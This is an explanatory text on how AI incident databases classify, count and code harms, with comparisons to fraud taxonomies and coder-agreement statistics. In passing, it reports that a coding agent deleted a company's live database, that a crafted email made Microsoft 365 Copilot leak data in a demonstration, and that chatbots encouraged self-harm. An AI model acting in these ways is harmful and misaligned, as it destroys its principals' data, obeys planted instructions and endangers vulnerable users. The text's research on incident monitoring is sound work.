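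Some harms have no obvious boundaries. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. AIID has one entry for it. Paeth and colleagues describe a tension between recording a single umbrella event and recording a separate incident for each family. The dates don't settle this, because it is unclear when the faulty components came into use, and the harm continued after the accusations, with many children taken into foster care. In some other cases, editors cannot separate the events. For example, investigations of car crashes sometimes group many accidents together without enough technical detail to tell them apart. Sidhu and colleagues still list as open questions when an incident begins and ends, whether repeats count once or many times, and how to count harm spread across many people or deployments.

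### Finding the existing entry

As the collection grows, editors also find it harder to check whether an event is already there. Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025) tested software that suggests which existing incidents a new report may belong to in *Automating AI Failure Tracking*. A language model turns the text of the report and of each incident into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The software then compares these lists and ranks the incidents by their similarity to the report.

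The data included 815 incidents and 3,805 reports. With both titles and descriptions, the best model placed the correct incident among its top three for 98.2% of test reports. With titles alone, this fell to 77.2%, and a standard keyword search reached 58.4%. In another test, the researchers added training reports in batches, in date order. The top-three figure rose from 92.1% to 95.3%, with a drop to 88.3% in between.

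This is good enough to save editors a lot of searching, but every report in the test already belonged to an incident in the database. The software always returns a ranked list of existing incidents, even when the report describes a new one. Russo and colleagues did not test whether it could recognise a new incident, or whether it could tell a second report of one crash from the first report of a very similar crash, which is the distinction that matters most for the count. An editor who trusts the top suggestion too readily will merge separate events and undercount. It is safer to use the software to find candidates and have an editor compare the dates, places and people before attaching the report.

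### Twelve entries, up to 110,025 harms

Even without duplicates, a count of database entries can be misleading, because some entries cover one person and others cover thousands. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, looked for conversations in which chatbots had encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm among US users. They used a language model to search AIID for matching entries and estimate the number of harms in each.

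It found two matches for 2024, with one harm each. For 2025 it found 12, with an estimated total of between 10,014 and 110,025 harms. A sixfold rise in entries had therefore produced at least a 5,000-fold rise in harms. The researchers read the 12 entries and found six cases about individuals, three reports of safety tests and three "composite narratives", which describe a general pattern of harm. Two of the composite narratives accounted for the rise in harms. One drew on an OpenAI statement about how many users showed signs of suicidal ideation, and the other on an assessment of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote various harms.

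The harm total therefore combines counts of different things. The question was about conversations, but one of the large entries concerns users and the other concerns chatbot characters, and both are added to six individual cases. A user can show signs of suicidal ideation even in a conversation where the chatbot responds well.

The same researchers found the opposite problem in OECD AIM, where the search produced eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed composite narratives and duplicates, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. Most of the apparent growth came from repeated coverage and general stories. The four remaining cases are of the same kind, but they are far too few to measure how common the harm is.

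An entry based on a composite narrative should have its own record type, as AIID already intends for aggregate studies that identify no specific events. For other entries, editors could record the number of people harmed in a separate field, with low and high estimates, the unit and the source. Researchers counting people could then exclude entries whose unit is "chatbot characters".

### One fault under four rules

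Suppose a pharmacy chain's chatbot mixes up customers' records after a faulty update, harming 40 people. Six take the wrong dose and fall ill, 24 pay for medicine they don't need, and 30 have their prescriptions shown to a stranger. These groups overlap. Four people suffer all three harms, two fall ill and lose money, ten lose money and privacy, eight only lose money, and 16 only lose privacy. For rules that keep just one harm, the codebook ranks physical harm first, then financial loss, then loss of privacy.

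| Counting rule | Physical | Financial | Privacy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per incident, most serious harm only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| One per incident for each type of harm | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| One per victim, most serious harm only | 6 | 18 | 16 | 40 |
| Every type of harm to every victim | 6 | 24 | 30 | 60 |

The totals range from 1 to 60. Physical harm is the most common under the first rule, three harms tie under the second, financial harm is the most common under the third, and privacy harm is the most common under the fourth. Under the third rule, 14 of the 30 privacy breaches go unrecorded, even with no coding errors, because the same person also suffered a more serious harm. Correia makes the same point about hacking and fraud.

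The result of the third rule also depends on the ranking. If the codebook placed privacy above financial loss, the same 40 people would count as six physical, 26 privacy and eight financial harms. Police can at least base their ranking on the sentences the law sets for each crime. No equivalent scale exists for AI harms, so editors would have to choose and defend their own.

For most AI databases, the second rule is the most practical because it needs only evidence that each type of harm occurred. The third and fourth require facts about each victim that news stories rarely contain. An article might report that the fault affected 40 customers and that six fell ill, but not how many of the six also lost money. Even with all four figures (40, 6, 24 and 30), a coder could not work out the 18 and 16 in the third row without knowing how the groups overlapped. The second rule's main weakness is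 that an incident with one victim counts as much as one with 40, so the separate field for people harmed is still necessary.

### When to allow several labels

Coders sometimes want two labels because the taxonomy mixes failures with harms. In the Air Canada case, the failure was the chatbot's false information and the harm was the customer's financial loss. These belong in separate fields, each of which may need only one label. Sidhu and colleagues similarly distinguish taxonomies of causes from taxonomies of harms.

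A single label works well when the categories exclude each other or when the code triggers one action, such as sending a report to a particular team. The shares add up to 100% and are easy to compare, and agreement between coders is simpler to measure. But when a report describes several harms, choosing one label requires a ranking, and the harms ranked lowest will always look rarer than they are.

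Assigning several labels is better when an event causes different harms and the database exists to help people find and study incidents. A privacy researcher should be able to find the pharmacy case even though six people fell ill. With several labels, the shares no longer add up to 100%, so a chart should use the wording "share of incidents involving a privacy harm", not "share of harms". Incidents with more press coverage will also tend to collect more labels, because eleven articles mention more consequences than one does. The codebook can limit this by requiring a passage in the account showing that someone actually suffered each harm. A journalist's remark that the leak "could lead to fraud" would not justify a fraud label.

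When coders can't decide between two labels, they should not record both. If it is unclear from the account whether a customer lost money or only received a wrong quote, recording both makes one uncertain harm look like two certain ones. The coder should choose the better-supported label and mark it as uncertain, or use "not known".

If a database needs both simple headline totals and full detail, coders can record every harm the report supports and use a written ranking to mark one as the main harm. Analysts can then count each incident once, by its main harm, or count all the harms recorded for it.

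## Writing, testing and revising the categories

Whether coders record one main harm or every harm, the totals are useful only if coders can tell the harms apart, and that depends on how the list is written. Statisticians judge such lists by four principles, which a United Nations task force applied to crime in 2012. A list should be exhaustive and its categories mutually exclusive, so that every case fits exactly one category. It should also group similar categories together and describe each one in enough detail for a coder to apply it.

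These principles are easy to satisfy in theory, because an "other" category makes any list exhaustive and two very broad categories will rarely overlap. Sidhu and colleagues consider it an open problem whether an AI incident taxonomy can be both exhaustive and mutually exclusive without becoming too coarse to be informative. Researchers have already tried to build such a taxonomy for fraud, and their attempt shows what makes it difficult.

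### Building a taxonomy of fraud

*Framework for a Taxonomy of Fraud* (Beals, DeLiema and Deevy, 2015) applied the four principles to fraud, where the existing categories overlapped badly. Researchers had classified frauds by how the criminal contacted the victim ("mail fraud"), what they offered ("lottery fraud"), the trick they used ("advance fee fraud") or whom they targeted ("elder fraud"). A letter telling a 70-year-old that she has won a lottery and must pay a fee to collect her winnings fits all four categories. The project, based at Stanford University's Center on Longevity, worked with the US Bureau of Justice Statistics to create categories that could become questions in a national crime survey.

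The team based the main category on what the victim expected from the transaction: investment returns, a product or service, a job, a prize or grant, relief from a supposed debt, a gift to charity or a personal relationship. It recorded other features as attribute tags. The lottery letter is therefore prize and grant fraud, with tags for direct mail and an elderly victim. If "internet fraud" were also a main category, a prize scam sent by email would fit both. Analysts can instead count internet fraud by selecting every report with an internet tag.

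These seven categories form the second of up to five levels. The first level separates frauds against individuals from frauds against organisations, and the lower levels add detail. For example, the code 1.1.1.1.1 narrows from fraud against an individual (1) to investment fraud (1.1), securities fraud (1.1.1), company share fraud (1.1.1.1) and finally a penny stock scam. A coder who knows only that the victim bought fake securities can stop at 1.1.1. With a flat list, the coder would have to guess the type or choose "other".

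The team drafted the taxonomy after a workshop in January 2015 with specialists from government, universities and non-profit organisations. A separate panel of 14 reviewers, including staff from the FBI and the Securities and Exchange Commission, helped remove overlaps and confusing categories. The team then used the taxonomy to code 300 complaints from Consumer Sentinel. Around 30 experts had contributed by then, but the team still found gaps and unclear definitions, so it reorganised parts of the taxonomy and added more types of fraud.

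Beals and colleagues give no agreement figure for this trial. They thank a research assistant for helping to code the complaints, but don't say whether two people coded the same ones or how many complaints didn't fit the taxonomy. They also don't describe a second trial on new complaints, which would be a more informative test because they had revised the taxonomy to fit the first 300. The trial is a good reason to code real reports before publishing a taxonomy, but it can't show whether different coders would use this one in the same way.

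A few mistakes remained after all this checking. The tag CP stands for both a counterfeit payment and a perpetrator who was the victim's caregiver, while FP stands for both a female perpetrator and a family member. An analyst who searched for FP to study fraud within families would also retrieve frauds by women who had never met the victim. The AI Incident Database's *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (2025) includes unique identifiers in its criteria for new taxonomies for this reason. The worked example of a romance scam also uses the tag EF, for elder fraud, but the list has only EV, for elder victim.

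Deciding what to leave out was harder. Beals and colleagues excluded identity theft because the thief usually takes the information without the victim's knowledge or consent, whereas a fraud victim agrees to a transaction expecting something in return. The exclusion follows from their choice of main category, since a victim of identity theft has no expected benefit to code. But their taxonomy includes phishing websites, such as fake bank pages that trick people into entering their account details. These victims give away information and aren't buying anything, so phishing fits poorly under "products and services". Beals and colleagues acknowledge that most consumers don't know the difference between fraud and identity theft and report both to the same agencies. An agency that receives an identity theft complaint has to assign it a category, whereas a survey can leave identity theft to another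 questionnaire.

### Exclusions that tell the coder where to go

Under AIID's policy, definitions should be clear enough to settle disagreements between coders. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) publishes definitions for the codes in Consumer Sentinel, and the October 2024 list has more than 90. The best entries name cases that a coder might wrongly include. "Business Imposters" covers anyone who claims to work for a company, such as a bank or a well-known retailer, to get consumers to give information or do something, such as buy gift cards. It "does not include companies attempting to collect on consumer debt", and "Utility impostors are generally coded under Utilities".

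The note about utilities is more useful than the note about debt because it includes another code to use, while the note about debt only rules out this category. If a caller demands payment of a debt that never existed, the coder still has to work out whether the report belongs with complaints about real debt collectors.

The entry also overlaps with "Tech Support Scams", which covers scammers who claim to be technicians from a well-known company and so fit the definition of business imposters above. Neither published definition includes a rule for which code takes priority. Two careful coders could therefore code the same report differently, and more training would not prevent this.

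A similar gap caused most of the errors in the invented example of 20 reports, where both coders filed cloned-voice scams under false information. A short rule in the codebook's entry for "fraud" could fill it. The entry would include any attempt to get money by deception, even with a fake voice. It would exclude fake voices used to spread a false claim without an attempt to get money, which would go under "false information".

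### When "other" is the most common code

In the 13 months to March 2025, "other fraud", or NFIB90, was the most common code in Action Fraud's records, with 25% of offences. According to the Office for Statistics Regulation, between a quarter and a third of fraud records have this code before recoding. A shortage of categories doesn't explain this, since the Home Office rules list 62 for fraud. The code's share also seems to have grown, from 15% of cases in Correia's Welsh sample for 2014–16 to 23% in the sample for 2019–20.

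A large residual category is a warning sign, but it can have several causes. The list may lack a category for a common type of fraud, coders may be overlooking categories that exist, or the reports may contain too little detail to support any code. Each cause needs a different remedy, and someone has to read the reports to find out which cause is present.

Correia read the records of 33 crimes coded as NFIB90, reported by 25 victims. The most common type, at 36%, was courier fraud, in which someone phones the victim and claims to be a police officer or bank official. The Home Office rules had no code for it. But some other cases belonged in existing categories, such as romance fraud, online shopping fraud and credit card fraud. The police should not have recorded the phishing cases as crimes.

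The 36% is a very rough figure. Even if the 33 crimes had been a random sample, the true share could plausibly have been anywhere from 22% to 53%. They were not random, because Correia was studying repeat victims, and about three quarters of the incidents in the wider set chosen for close reading (252 of 332) came from people who had reported more than once. If 36% of all NFIB90 offences were courier fraud, moving them to their own category would still leave 16% of offences in the residual category, down from 25%.

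Correia proposes at least a tag for courier fraud, if not a new category. Frequent changes to the main categories make years harder to compare, but analysts can add a tag without recategorizing any reports. A tag would let police track courier fraud immediately while the Home Office decided whether it was common and stable enough for its own code.

A small residual category doesn't prove that a taxonomy is complete. The Stanford taxonomy sorts frauds against individuals into seven categories, according to the benefit the victim expects. Beals and colleagues intended these to cover every such fraud, so they provided no "other" at that level. Courier fraud fits badly, because a victim who hands savings to a supposed police officer for safekeeping expects none of the seven benefits. A coder would have to force the report into one of the seven categories, and a chart of the results would have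 no residual category and would not show the courier fraud.

At the lower levels, most branches of their taxonomy have an "other" code ending in 99. These codes are more informative than one residual category for the entire list. Analysts could infer roughly what kind of scam was new from a rise in 1.7.99, "other relationship and trust fraud", but from a rise in NFIB90 they could infer only that it was fraud. The high number also leaves room for new codes, so the team could add 1.7.3 without changing the meaning of any existing code.

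For AI incidents, categories based on technology are likely to go out of date fastest. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a taxonomy of methods designed before transformers, the type of model behind today's chatbots, would now put most incidents under "other". Physical injury and financial loss will still be useful categories when transformers are obsolete, so it makes sense to use harms as the main categories and technologies as tags. Beals and colleagues also treated payment methods as tags, since they expected them to change. Their 2015 list includes Bitcoin only as a way to pay a fraudster, but by October 2024 the FTC's definition of miscellaneous investments included virtual currency as something people buy.

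### Causes and harms in the AI taxonomies

The AI taxonomies record quite different things. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) lists the main fields in four AI incident databases, and the *List of taxonomies* from the AI Incident Database (AIID) describes the three sets of codes that AIID hosts. The table below adds whether each scheme describes an incident's cause or its harm, and how it treats harm that never happened.

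| Scheme | Main fields | Cause or harm | Harm that did not happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET harm taxonomy | Type of harm, who or what suffered it, link to the AI system | Harm | Separate levels, for tangible harm only |
| Goals, Methods, and Failures | Purpose of the system, technology, technical failure | Cause | No separate field |
| MIT causal taxonomy | Who or what caused it, intent, timing | Cause | No separate field |
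| MIT domain taxonomy | Seven domains with 24 subdomains | Both | No separate field |
| AIAAIC | Risk, harm, sector, system, governance | Both | Counts as an incident |
| OECD AIM | Type and severity of harm, people affected, location | Harm | Separate label, "hazard" |

Sidhu and colleagues put the MIT domain taxonomy among those that classify harm, but several of its domains describe causes. "Discrimination and toxicity" is a harm, while "AI system safety, failures & limitations" and "Human-computer interaction" describe what went wrong, so the Detroit arrest fits at least three domains. Better definitions would not remove the overlap, because an event always has both a cause and an effect. Cause and effect need separate fields, as in the Air Canada case.

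The mixture probably arose because MIT designed the taxonomy to organise risks described in research. "Over-reliance on AI" and "discrimination" can sensibly be separate entries in a list of risks, but a single incident can involve both. Sidhu and colleagues list adapting risk taxonomies to incidents as another unsolved problem.

CSET's taxonomy has a clearer structure, dividing harm into tangible harm, which an outsider could observe and verify, and intangible harm, which they generally could not. Tangible harm covers physical injury, financial loss and damage to property, infrastructure or the environment. For AIID, CSET's coders recorded three intangible harms of special interest: detrimental content, differential treatment and violations of rights or democratic norms. CSET separated tangible from intangible harm because people agree more readily about tangible harm. One incident that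 divided opinion involved an automatic camera at a Scottish football match, which kept mistaking the referee's bald head for the ball. Some people would describe the audience as annoyed and others as emotionally distressed.

CSET's researchers annotated about 100 AIID incidents over a year and used that experience to write the framework, whereas the Stanford team brought in real complaints only at the end. The cases helped CSET to draw boundaries that coders can apply consistently even if they disagree with them. A scraped knee counts as tangible harm. A formula that underestimated the risk of kidney disease in Black patients does not count as an AI harm, although it affected many people for decades, because CSET does not regard the formula as AI. The crash of an AI-powered train in Delhi does not count either, because staff had failed to apply the brakes after a maintenance check.

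The OECD's definition of an AI incident lists four groups of harm: health, critical infrastructure, rights, and property, communities or the environment. The OECD also uses this definition in its common reporting framework, which it intends as a global benchmark. The groups work well for deciding whether an event counts as an incident, but they are too broad for detailed statistics. For example, the Air Canada customer's loss would have to be coded as harm to property, which is in the same group as an oil spill. AIAAIC has separate fields for risk and harm, according to Kumar and colleagues' summary. This avoids the overlap in MIT's domains as long as coders treat risk and harm as different questions.

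### Harm that happened and harm that nearly did

The word "potential" has two meanings in these schemes. In the Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy, a "potential" technical failure is one that the coder suspects but can't confirm. In CSET's framework, potential harm is harm that has not happened. An incident that harmed someone can therefore still have a "potential" technical failure, so anyone combining the two sets of codes should rename one of the fields.

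CSET illustrates its levels with a self-driving car that misses a red light because of the angle of the sun. The same behaviour by the car counts as a harm event if the car injures a pedestrian, a near miss if the pedestrian jumps out of the way at the last second, and a harm issue if the junction is empty. A harm issue is a fault that could plausibly cause harm later.

AIID defines near harm slightly differently. Under Atherton and McGregor's rules, something outside the system must have prevented the outcome. A robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power qualifies, but one that detects its own fault and shuts down usually does not. The rules also cover a voice-cloning scam that a bank employee stops just before the victim sends the money. CSET requires luck or an "atypical intervention", so its coders might code the scam differently if the bank's staff routinely question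 large transfers. The OECD would call the attempted scam a hazard, and AIAAIC would call it an incident.

These differences can greatly change totals. Kumar and colleagues built a registry of 487 public cases involving AI agents, which are systems that take actions such as running code or sending emails. In one case, recorded as realised harm, a coding agent reportedly deleted a company's live database. In another, recorded as a demonstration, researchers showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data, but there was no evidence that any customer was harmed.

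Of the 487 records, 184 (38%) involve realised harm, but the share depends almost entirely on how the case became public. Harm occurred in 179 of the 202 records of real attacks and failures with no attacker, but in only five of the 285 records of security disclosures and research demonstrations. If researchers published twice as many demonstrations next year, a chart of all "incidents" would rise steeply even if the number of harmful cases stayed the same. Because the registry records outcome and source in separate fields, analysts can avoid mistaking such a rise for an increase in harm.

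Reports don't always contain enough detail to distinguish harm from a near miss. Under CSET's first taxonomy, coders recorded whether each incident had caused harm or been a near miss. Of the 100 incidents with answers shown in the AI Incident Database, 41 were coded as harm, 15 as near misses and 44 as unclear or unknown. That many unclear answers is a warning sign, as a large "other" category would be. In its later taxonomy, CSET kept the distinction for tangible harm but dropped it for intangible harm, partly because the reports often lacked enough detail. Dropping the distinction loses information only if the coders' answers would have been better than guesses.

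The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* rates each type of harm from "Negligible" to "Catastrophic", and "Negligible" includes incidents with no reported harm of that type. A car that narrowly misses a pedestrian would presumably be rated "Negligible" for physical harm, as would a biased hiring tool that never put anyone in danger. A separate "none reported" value would let researchers distinguish minor injuries from missing information, and a near-miss tag would let them find incidents like the first.

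### One fatal crash under three schemes

In 2018 a self-driving Uber struck and killed a pedestrian in Arizona. According to CSET, the car's AI model was poor at classifying jaywalkers as pedestrians, so it recognised this one too late. AIID lists the crash as Incident 4. The codes below come from applying each scheme's definitions to CSET's account, not from the labels on AIID's website.

| Scheme | Code | Reason |
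|---|---|---|
| CSET harm taxonomy | Tangible harm event, physical health or safety | An identifiable person died, and the model's late recognition contributed |
| Goals, Methods, and Failures | Goal: autonomous driving. Failure: distributional bias, "potential" | The training data may have had too few jaywalkers, but this is an inference |
| MIT causal and domain taxonomies | AI, unintentional, post-deployment. AI system safety, failures & limitations | The car acted on a wrong classification, and nobody intended the crash |

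The CSET code is the easiest to assign. Under the CSET definitions on the AI Incident Database, it depends on whether someone could in theory identify the person or thing harmed, and here they clearly could. The technical failure is harder to code, because knowing that a model missed a jaywalker doesn't explain why. MIT's "post-deployment" is also debatable, because Uber was still testing its self-driving cars, but on public roads. A codebook could settle this with one sentence on whether deployment begins when a system first operates in public or when customers can use it.

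The three sets of codes are compatible because each describes a different aspect of the incident. If the pedestrian had jumped clear, the CSET code would change to a near miss and everything else in the table would stay the same. If someone had sabotaged the car, MIT's code for intent would change but the CSET code would not. With causes and harms in separate fields, researchers can combine them, for instance to count how many unintentional failures led to physical injury. They could not do this if coders had to choose between "system failure" and "physical harm" in a single list.

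### Changing the list without losing the trend

Any taxonomy that lasts will need new categories, and each change makes earlier figures harder to compare with later ones. A database should at least store the taxonomy's version number with every code. For example, Sidhu and colleagues give 24 subdomains for the MIT domain taxonomy, but AIID's list of taxonomies gives 23. Most likely, MIT added one and AIID's page still has the old number. Without a version number, a researcher can't tell whether a coder in an earlier year rejected the extra category or never had it as an option.

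The MIT AI Risk Repository has also revised the harm scale in its *AI Incident Tracker*. An earlier version had ten types of harm, based on CSET's taxonomy. The current one has 13, after adding psychological harm, epistemic harm, and child sexual exploitation and abuse. If MIT applied the new codes only to new incidents, psychological harm would seem to begin in the year of the change.

AIID faces this problem with its own tags. Version 2 of the editors' guide, dated 1 October 2026, expanded the vocabulary for AI agents and coding assistants, and for harmed interests such as privacy and environmental quality. Editors may update an older record without researching which systems were involved. Atherton and McGregor recommend filling in the gaps when the evidence is readily available or through an audit with a defined scope. This is sensible for a small team, but the counts for some of these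 tags will probably rise after October 2026 simply because editors have started using them. A researcher could avoid the problem by choosing one tag and checking whether it applies to each older record before charting it.

An agency with too many records to recode can code a sample under both the old and the new list. Suppose a fraud agency introduces a code for courier fraud. In the last year under the old list, it put 10,000 reports under "other fraud" and 5,000 under "bank and card fraud". Coders take 200 reports at random from each category and recode them with the new list.

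| Old code | Sample | Now courier fraud | Now another existing code | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other fraud | 200 | 72 | 28 | 100 |
| Bank and card fraud | 200 | 10 | 0 | 190 |

If these samples are typical, 36% of the 10,000 "other" reports and 5% of the 5,000 bank and card reports were courier fraud, or 3,850 in total. If the agency then records 4,000 courier frauds in the first year of the new code, a simple chart will show a jump from zero to 4,000, but the real increase would be about 4%. With samples of this size, the estimate of 3,850 could be wrong by roughly 700 in either direction, so courier fraud might even have fallen, but the samples are more than large enough to show that the jump from zero is not real.

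The 28 reports that moved to another existing code had been miscoded under the old list. Coders should mark such cases separately, or the agency will credit its new taxonomy with corrections it could have made under the old one. The results also apply only to the period sampled. The "other" category from ten years earlier may have contained a very different mixture of frauds, and would need its own sample.

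The Office for Statistics Regulation expected the replacement of Action Fraud to create breaks of this kind, and it recommended that ONS, the Home Office and City of London Police review the effects together. The police and the Home Office were also planning to revise the 62 categories. If both changes affect the same year's figures, a sample coded under both lists can show the effect of the new categories but not of the new questions that victims answer. The figures would be easier to interpret if the new list came at least a year after the new service.

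AI incident databases are small enough for a language model to relabel every incident whenever the list of categories changes. Relabeling removes the false start date that a new category would otherwise have, but it doesn't correct for changes in what reporters wrote down. A journalist covering a wrongful arrest in 2018 may not have asked about the man's mental health, so even a perfect coder would find no psychological harm in the article. Recent coverage may discuss mental health more often because the subject has become more prominent. The database should keep the old codes, since researchers may have published results based on them.

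A taxonomy can show a trend only if someone keeps applying it. According to Sidhu and colleagues, no taxonomy on AIID covers the whole database. Partial coding is still useful for research on the cases it covers. CSET's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, for example, uses more than 200 annotated incidents to study how harm comes about. But those codes can't show whether the pattern is different in uncoded incidents. Under its policy, AIID prefers contributors who intend to maintain their taxonomy and apply it to new incidents.

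### Matching one organisation's codes to another's

Organisations that want to combine their records need a mapping, a set of rules for converting one list of codes into another. City of London Police and Cifas wrote one shortly after Action Fraud began, to put industry reports into Home Office categories. At first the mapping had little effect on recorded crimes, because police recorded fewer than 5% of the reports from Cifas and UK Finance as crimes and kept the rest as information. City of London Police said its new service would treat every Cifas report as a crime. With more than 400,000 Cifas reports a year, one bad mapping rule could miscategorise thousands of crimes.

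Mappings often work in only one direction. The FTC puts all scams with counterfeit cheques under "Fake Check Scams", even if the scammer posed as a romantic partner. Under the Stanford taxonomy, that case would be a romance scam with an added tag for the counterfeit payment. To convert Stanford codes to FTC codes, an analyst can move every report with that tag into "Fake Check Scams", after excluding reports where the same abbreviation stands for a caregiver. The FTC codes alone can't be converted back, because a fake cheque scam could be a romance scam, a bogus job as a mystery shopper or a fake buyer for something the victim was selling. An analyst would have to read the complaint to find out which.

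The same difficulty arises if an organisation that sends reports to Consumer Sentinel has one category for impersonation, while the FTC has separate codes for business, government, and family and friend imposters. Mapping the broad code to a general category, such as "imposter, type unknown", is then better than choosing the most common type. Keeping the sender's code next to the new one also lets analysts correct the mapping later.

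Matching category names can be misleading too. The household crime survey for England and Wales has a category called "other fraud", which the Office for Statistics Regulation matches to the police categories for investment, charity and insurance fraud. The police code NFIB90 is also called "other fraud", but the regulator's comparison gives it no equivalent in the survey. A chart comparing "other fraud" in the two sources would compare different crimes.

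Analysts sometimes need to map detailed codes to broader groups within one organisation's data, because many of the codes contain too few cases to study. Correia grouped the police codes into nine types of fraud and two of computer misuse, but found little guidance on how to do this. Two police forces could therefore group the same codes differently and publish figures that appear to disagree. A standard grouping, with its own version number, would prevent this.

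Kumar and colleagues provide a good model for coding AI incidents. They mapped their registry to a list of ten security risks for AI agents from OWASP, an organisation that publishes software security guidance. The mapping has a version number and written rules, and it separates codes assigned by rule from those assigned by a person. Of the 487 records, 451 received at least one OWASP code. They marked the other 36 as out of scope instead of forcing them into the nearest category.

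A mapping from one set of categories to another can't add information that the original codes don't contain. MIT's domain for system failures includes both the fatal Uber crash and failures that hurt nobody, so a researcher who wants CSET's harm categories for those incidents has to reread the reports.

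## Measuring whether coders agree

A codebook is supposed to lead different people to the same code for the same report. To test this, two or more coders code the same reports separately and compare their answers. If they often differ, either many of the codes are wrong or the categories have no clear meaning. Coders can also agree on a wrong code, as in the invented example where two coders both filed cloned-voice scams under false information. Measuring agreement early is still worthwhile because it requires no expert panel and shows which rules to rewrite.

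### The training cycle

Coders should first read the codebook, then code practice reports that already have settled answers and go through their mistakes with someone experienced. At least one coder should have had no part in writing the codebook. The people who wrote it know what they meant by a vague definition, so they can agree by following rules they never wrote down.

The coders then work alone, as MIT's reviewers did in their pilot, and code the same random sample of real reports. For each code, they should note the supporting passage and their reason, as Paeth and colleagues describe for the Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy. Otherwise, they may not remember why they chose a code when they have to explain it two weeks later.

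Agreement has to be calculated at this point, before anyone discusses the reports. After a discussion the coders will usually have settled on one answer, so agreement will be close to 100% even if the codebook is poor. A junior coder may have given way to a senior one. The useful figure is how often two people independently choose the same code, because most database teams can afford only one coder for most reports, and that coder has nobody to consult.

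The coders should calculate agreement for each category as well as overall, then discuss the reports they coded differently. Some differences are slips, such as a missed paragraph, and need no new rule. Others arise because the report lacks a fact, and the right answer may be "not known". The most useful differences expose a gap in the codebook. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, includes a case in which a school's weapons detector mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun and armed police handcuffed the student. One coder might call this physical harm and another a loss of liberty. The researchers chose loss of liberty because the student had no bodily injury. If the codebook includes that reason, coders can decide similar cases the same way.

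After revising the codebook, the coders need fresh reports for the next round, because they will remember the answers to the old reports and the new rules were written to fit those reports. The rounds can stop when agreement no longer improves, but it is sensible to keep double-coding a small random share of reports, since new coders join and existing coders develop habits.

*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) follows most of this cycle for 156 failures in online AI services. Two people coded about a fifth of the failures by root cause, using a draft rulebook with four categories, then reconciled their differences and refined the rules. Five engineers then coded about 31 failures each. To check their work, the team recoded a random 31 failures, and about 90% of the new codes matched the old ones. However, the engineers had coded almost the whole dataset between them, so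 the check probably included a few of the failures used to refine the rules.

Testing is often on a smaller scale. For *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), a taxonomy of AI security incidents, two of the authors coded 16 incidents, and three coded another five after improving the taxonomy. That is enough to find confusing definitions, but five incidents are too few to estimate how often coders will agree, especially in categories that none of the five belong to.

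### Allowing for chance

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of reports that coders gave the same code. It is easy to understand but can be misleading when most reports belong in one category. Suppose 5% of reports involve a death. Two coders who each marked a random 5% as fatal would still agree on about 90% of reports.

Cohen's kappa adjusts for this:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

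Po is the proportion of reports on which the two coders agree, and Pe is the proportion on which they would be expected to agree by chance. Pe is the sum, across all categories, of the share of reports the first coder assigned to a category multiplied by the share the second coder assigned to it. Kappa is 1 if the coders always agree, 0 if they agree as often as chance predicts, and negative if they agree less often than that.

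In the earlier example of 20 reports, Coder A used fraud 4 times, false information 12 times and privacy 4 times. Coder B used them 3, 13 and 4 times. Pe is therefore (4 × 3 + 12 × 13 + 4 × 4) / 400 = 0.46. Since the two agreed on 95% of reports, kappa is (0.95 − 0.46) / 0.54, or about 0.91. This score is very high even though both coders made the same mistake on five of the 20 reports, because kappa corrects for agreement expected from random coding but not for agreement caused by a shared misunderstanding.

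Small samples also make kappa uncertain. The check on 31 service failures gave a kappa of 0.89, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.75 to 1.00. These figures are consistent with agreement on 29 of the 31 failures. Two more disagreements would have lowered kappa to roughly 0.78.

### When a category is rare

Suppose two coders decide whether each of 100 reports involves a particular harm. The table compares a rare harm with a common one. In both cases the coders disagree on four reports, and each coder says yes to two of those four.

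| | Rare harm | Common harm |
|---|---|---|
| Both coders say yes | 2 | 48 |
| Both coders say no | 94 | 48 |
| Only one coder says yes | 4 | 4 |
| Percent agreement | 96% | 96% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.48 | 0.92 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Both said yes, out of reports where either did | 2 of 6 (33%) | 48 of 52 (92%) |

Suppose two coders agree on 96% of reports for both a rare harm and a common one. For the rare harm, each coder says yes to 4% of reports. The agreement expected by chance (Pe) is 0.04 × 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.96 = 0.923, so kappa is (0.96 − 0.923) / (1 − 0.923), or about 0.48. For the common harm, each says yes to half, so Pe is 0.5 and kappa is 0.92.

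Some researchers see the lower kappa as a paradox, because the coders disagreed equally often in both cases. To address this, the statistician Kilem Gwet proposed AC1, which has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement (Pe) differently. For a yes/no code, Pe is 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of yes codes. With q at 0.04, Pe is only 0.077, and AC1 is 0.96. The reasoning is that coders who say no to 94 reports are mostly not guessing, since those reports plainly don't involve the harm.

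That is a fair point about the 94 reports, but people who run a database usually care more about the other six. Each coder would publish a count of four cases of the rare harm, though only two of the cases would be the same. Neither the matching totals nor AC1 would reveal this disagreement, and a researcher who wanted to study these cases would get a substantially different set from each coder.

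In *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026), two annotators labeled the reported responses to AI incidents in 300 records. One gave the label "Conflict of Interest Protections" to three records and the other gave it to eight, with only one record in common. Percent agreement was 97% and kappa was 0.17. AC1 would have been 0.97 by the formula above.

Rarity doesn't always produce a low kappa, though. The same annotators each gave "Environmental Impact Management" to the same ten records, so kappa was 1.00. People can easily tell whether a response concerns the environment, but deciding what counts as protection against a conflict of interest is harder, and the annotators had no definition to help them.

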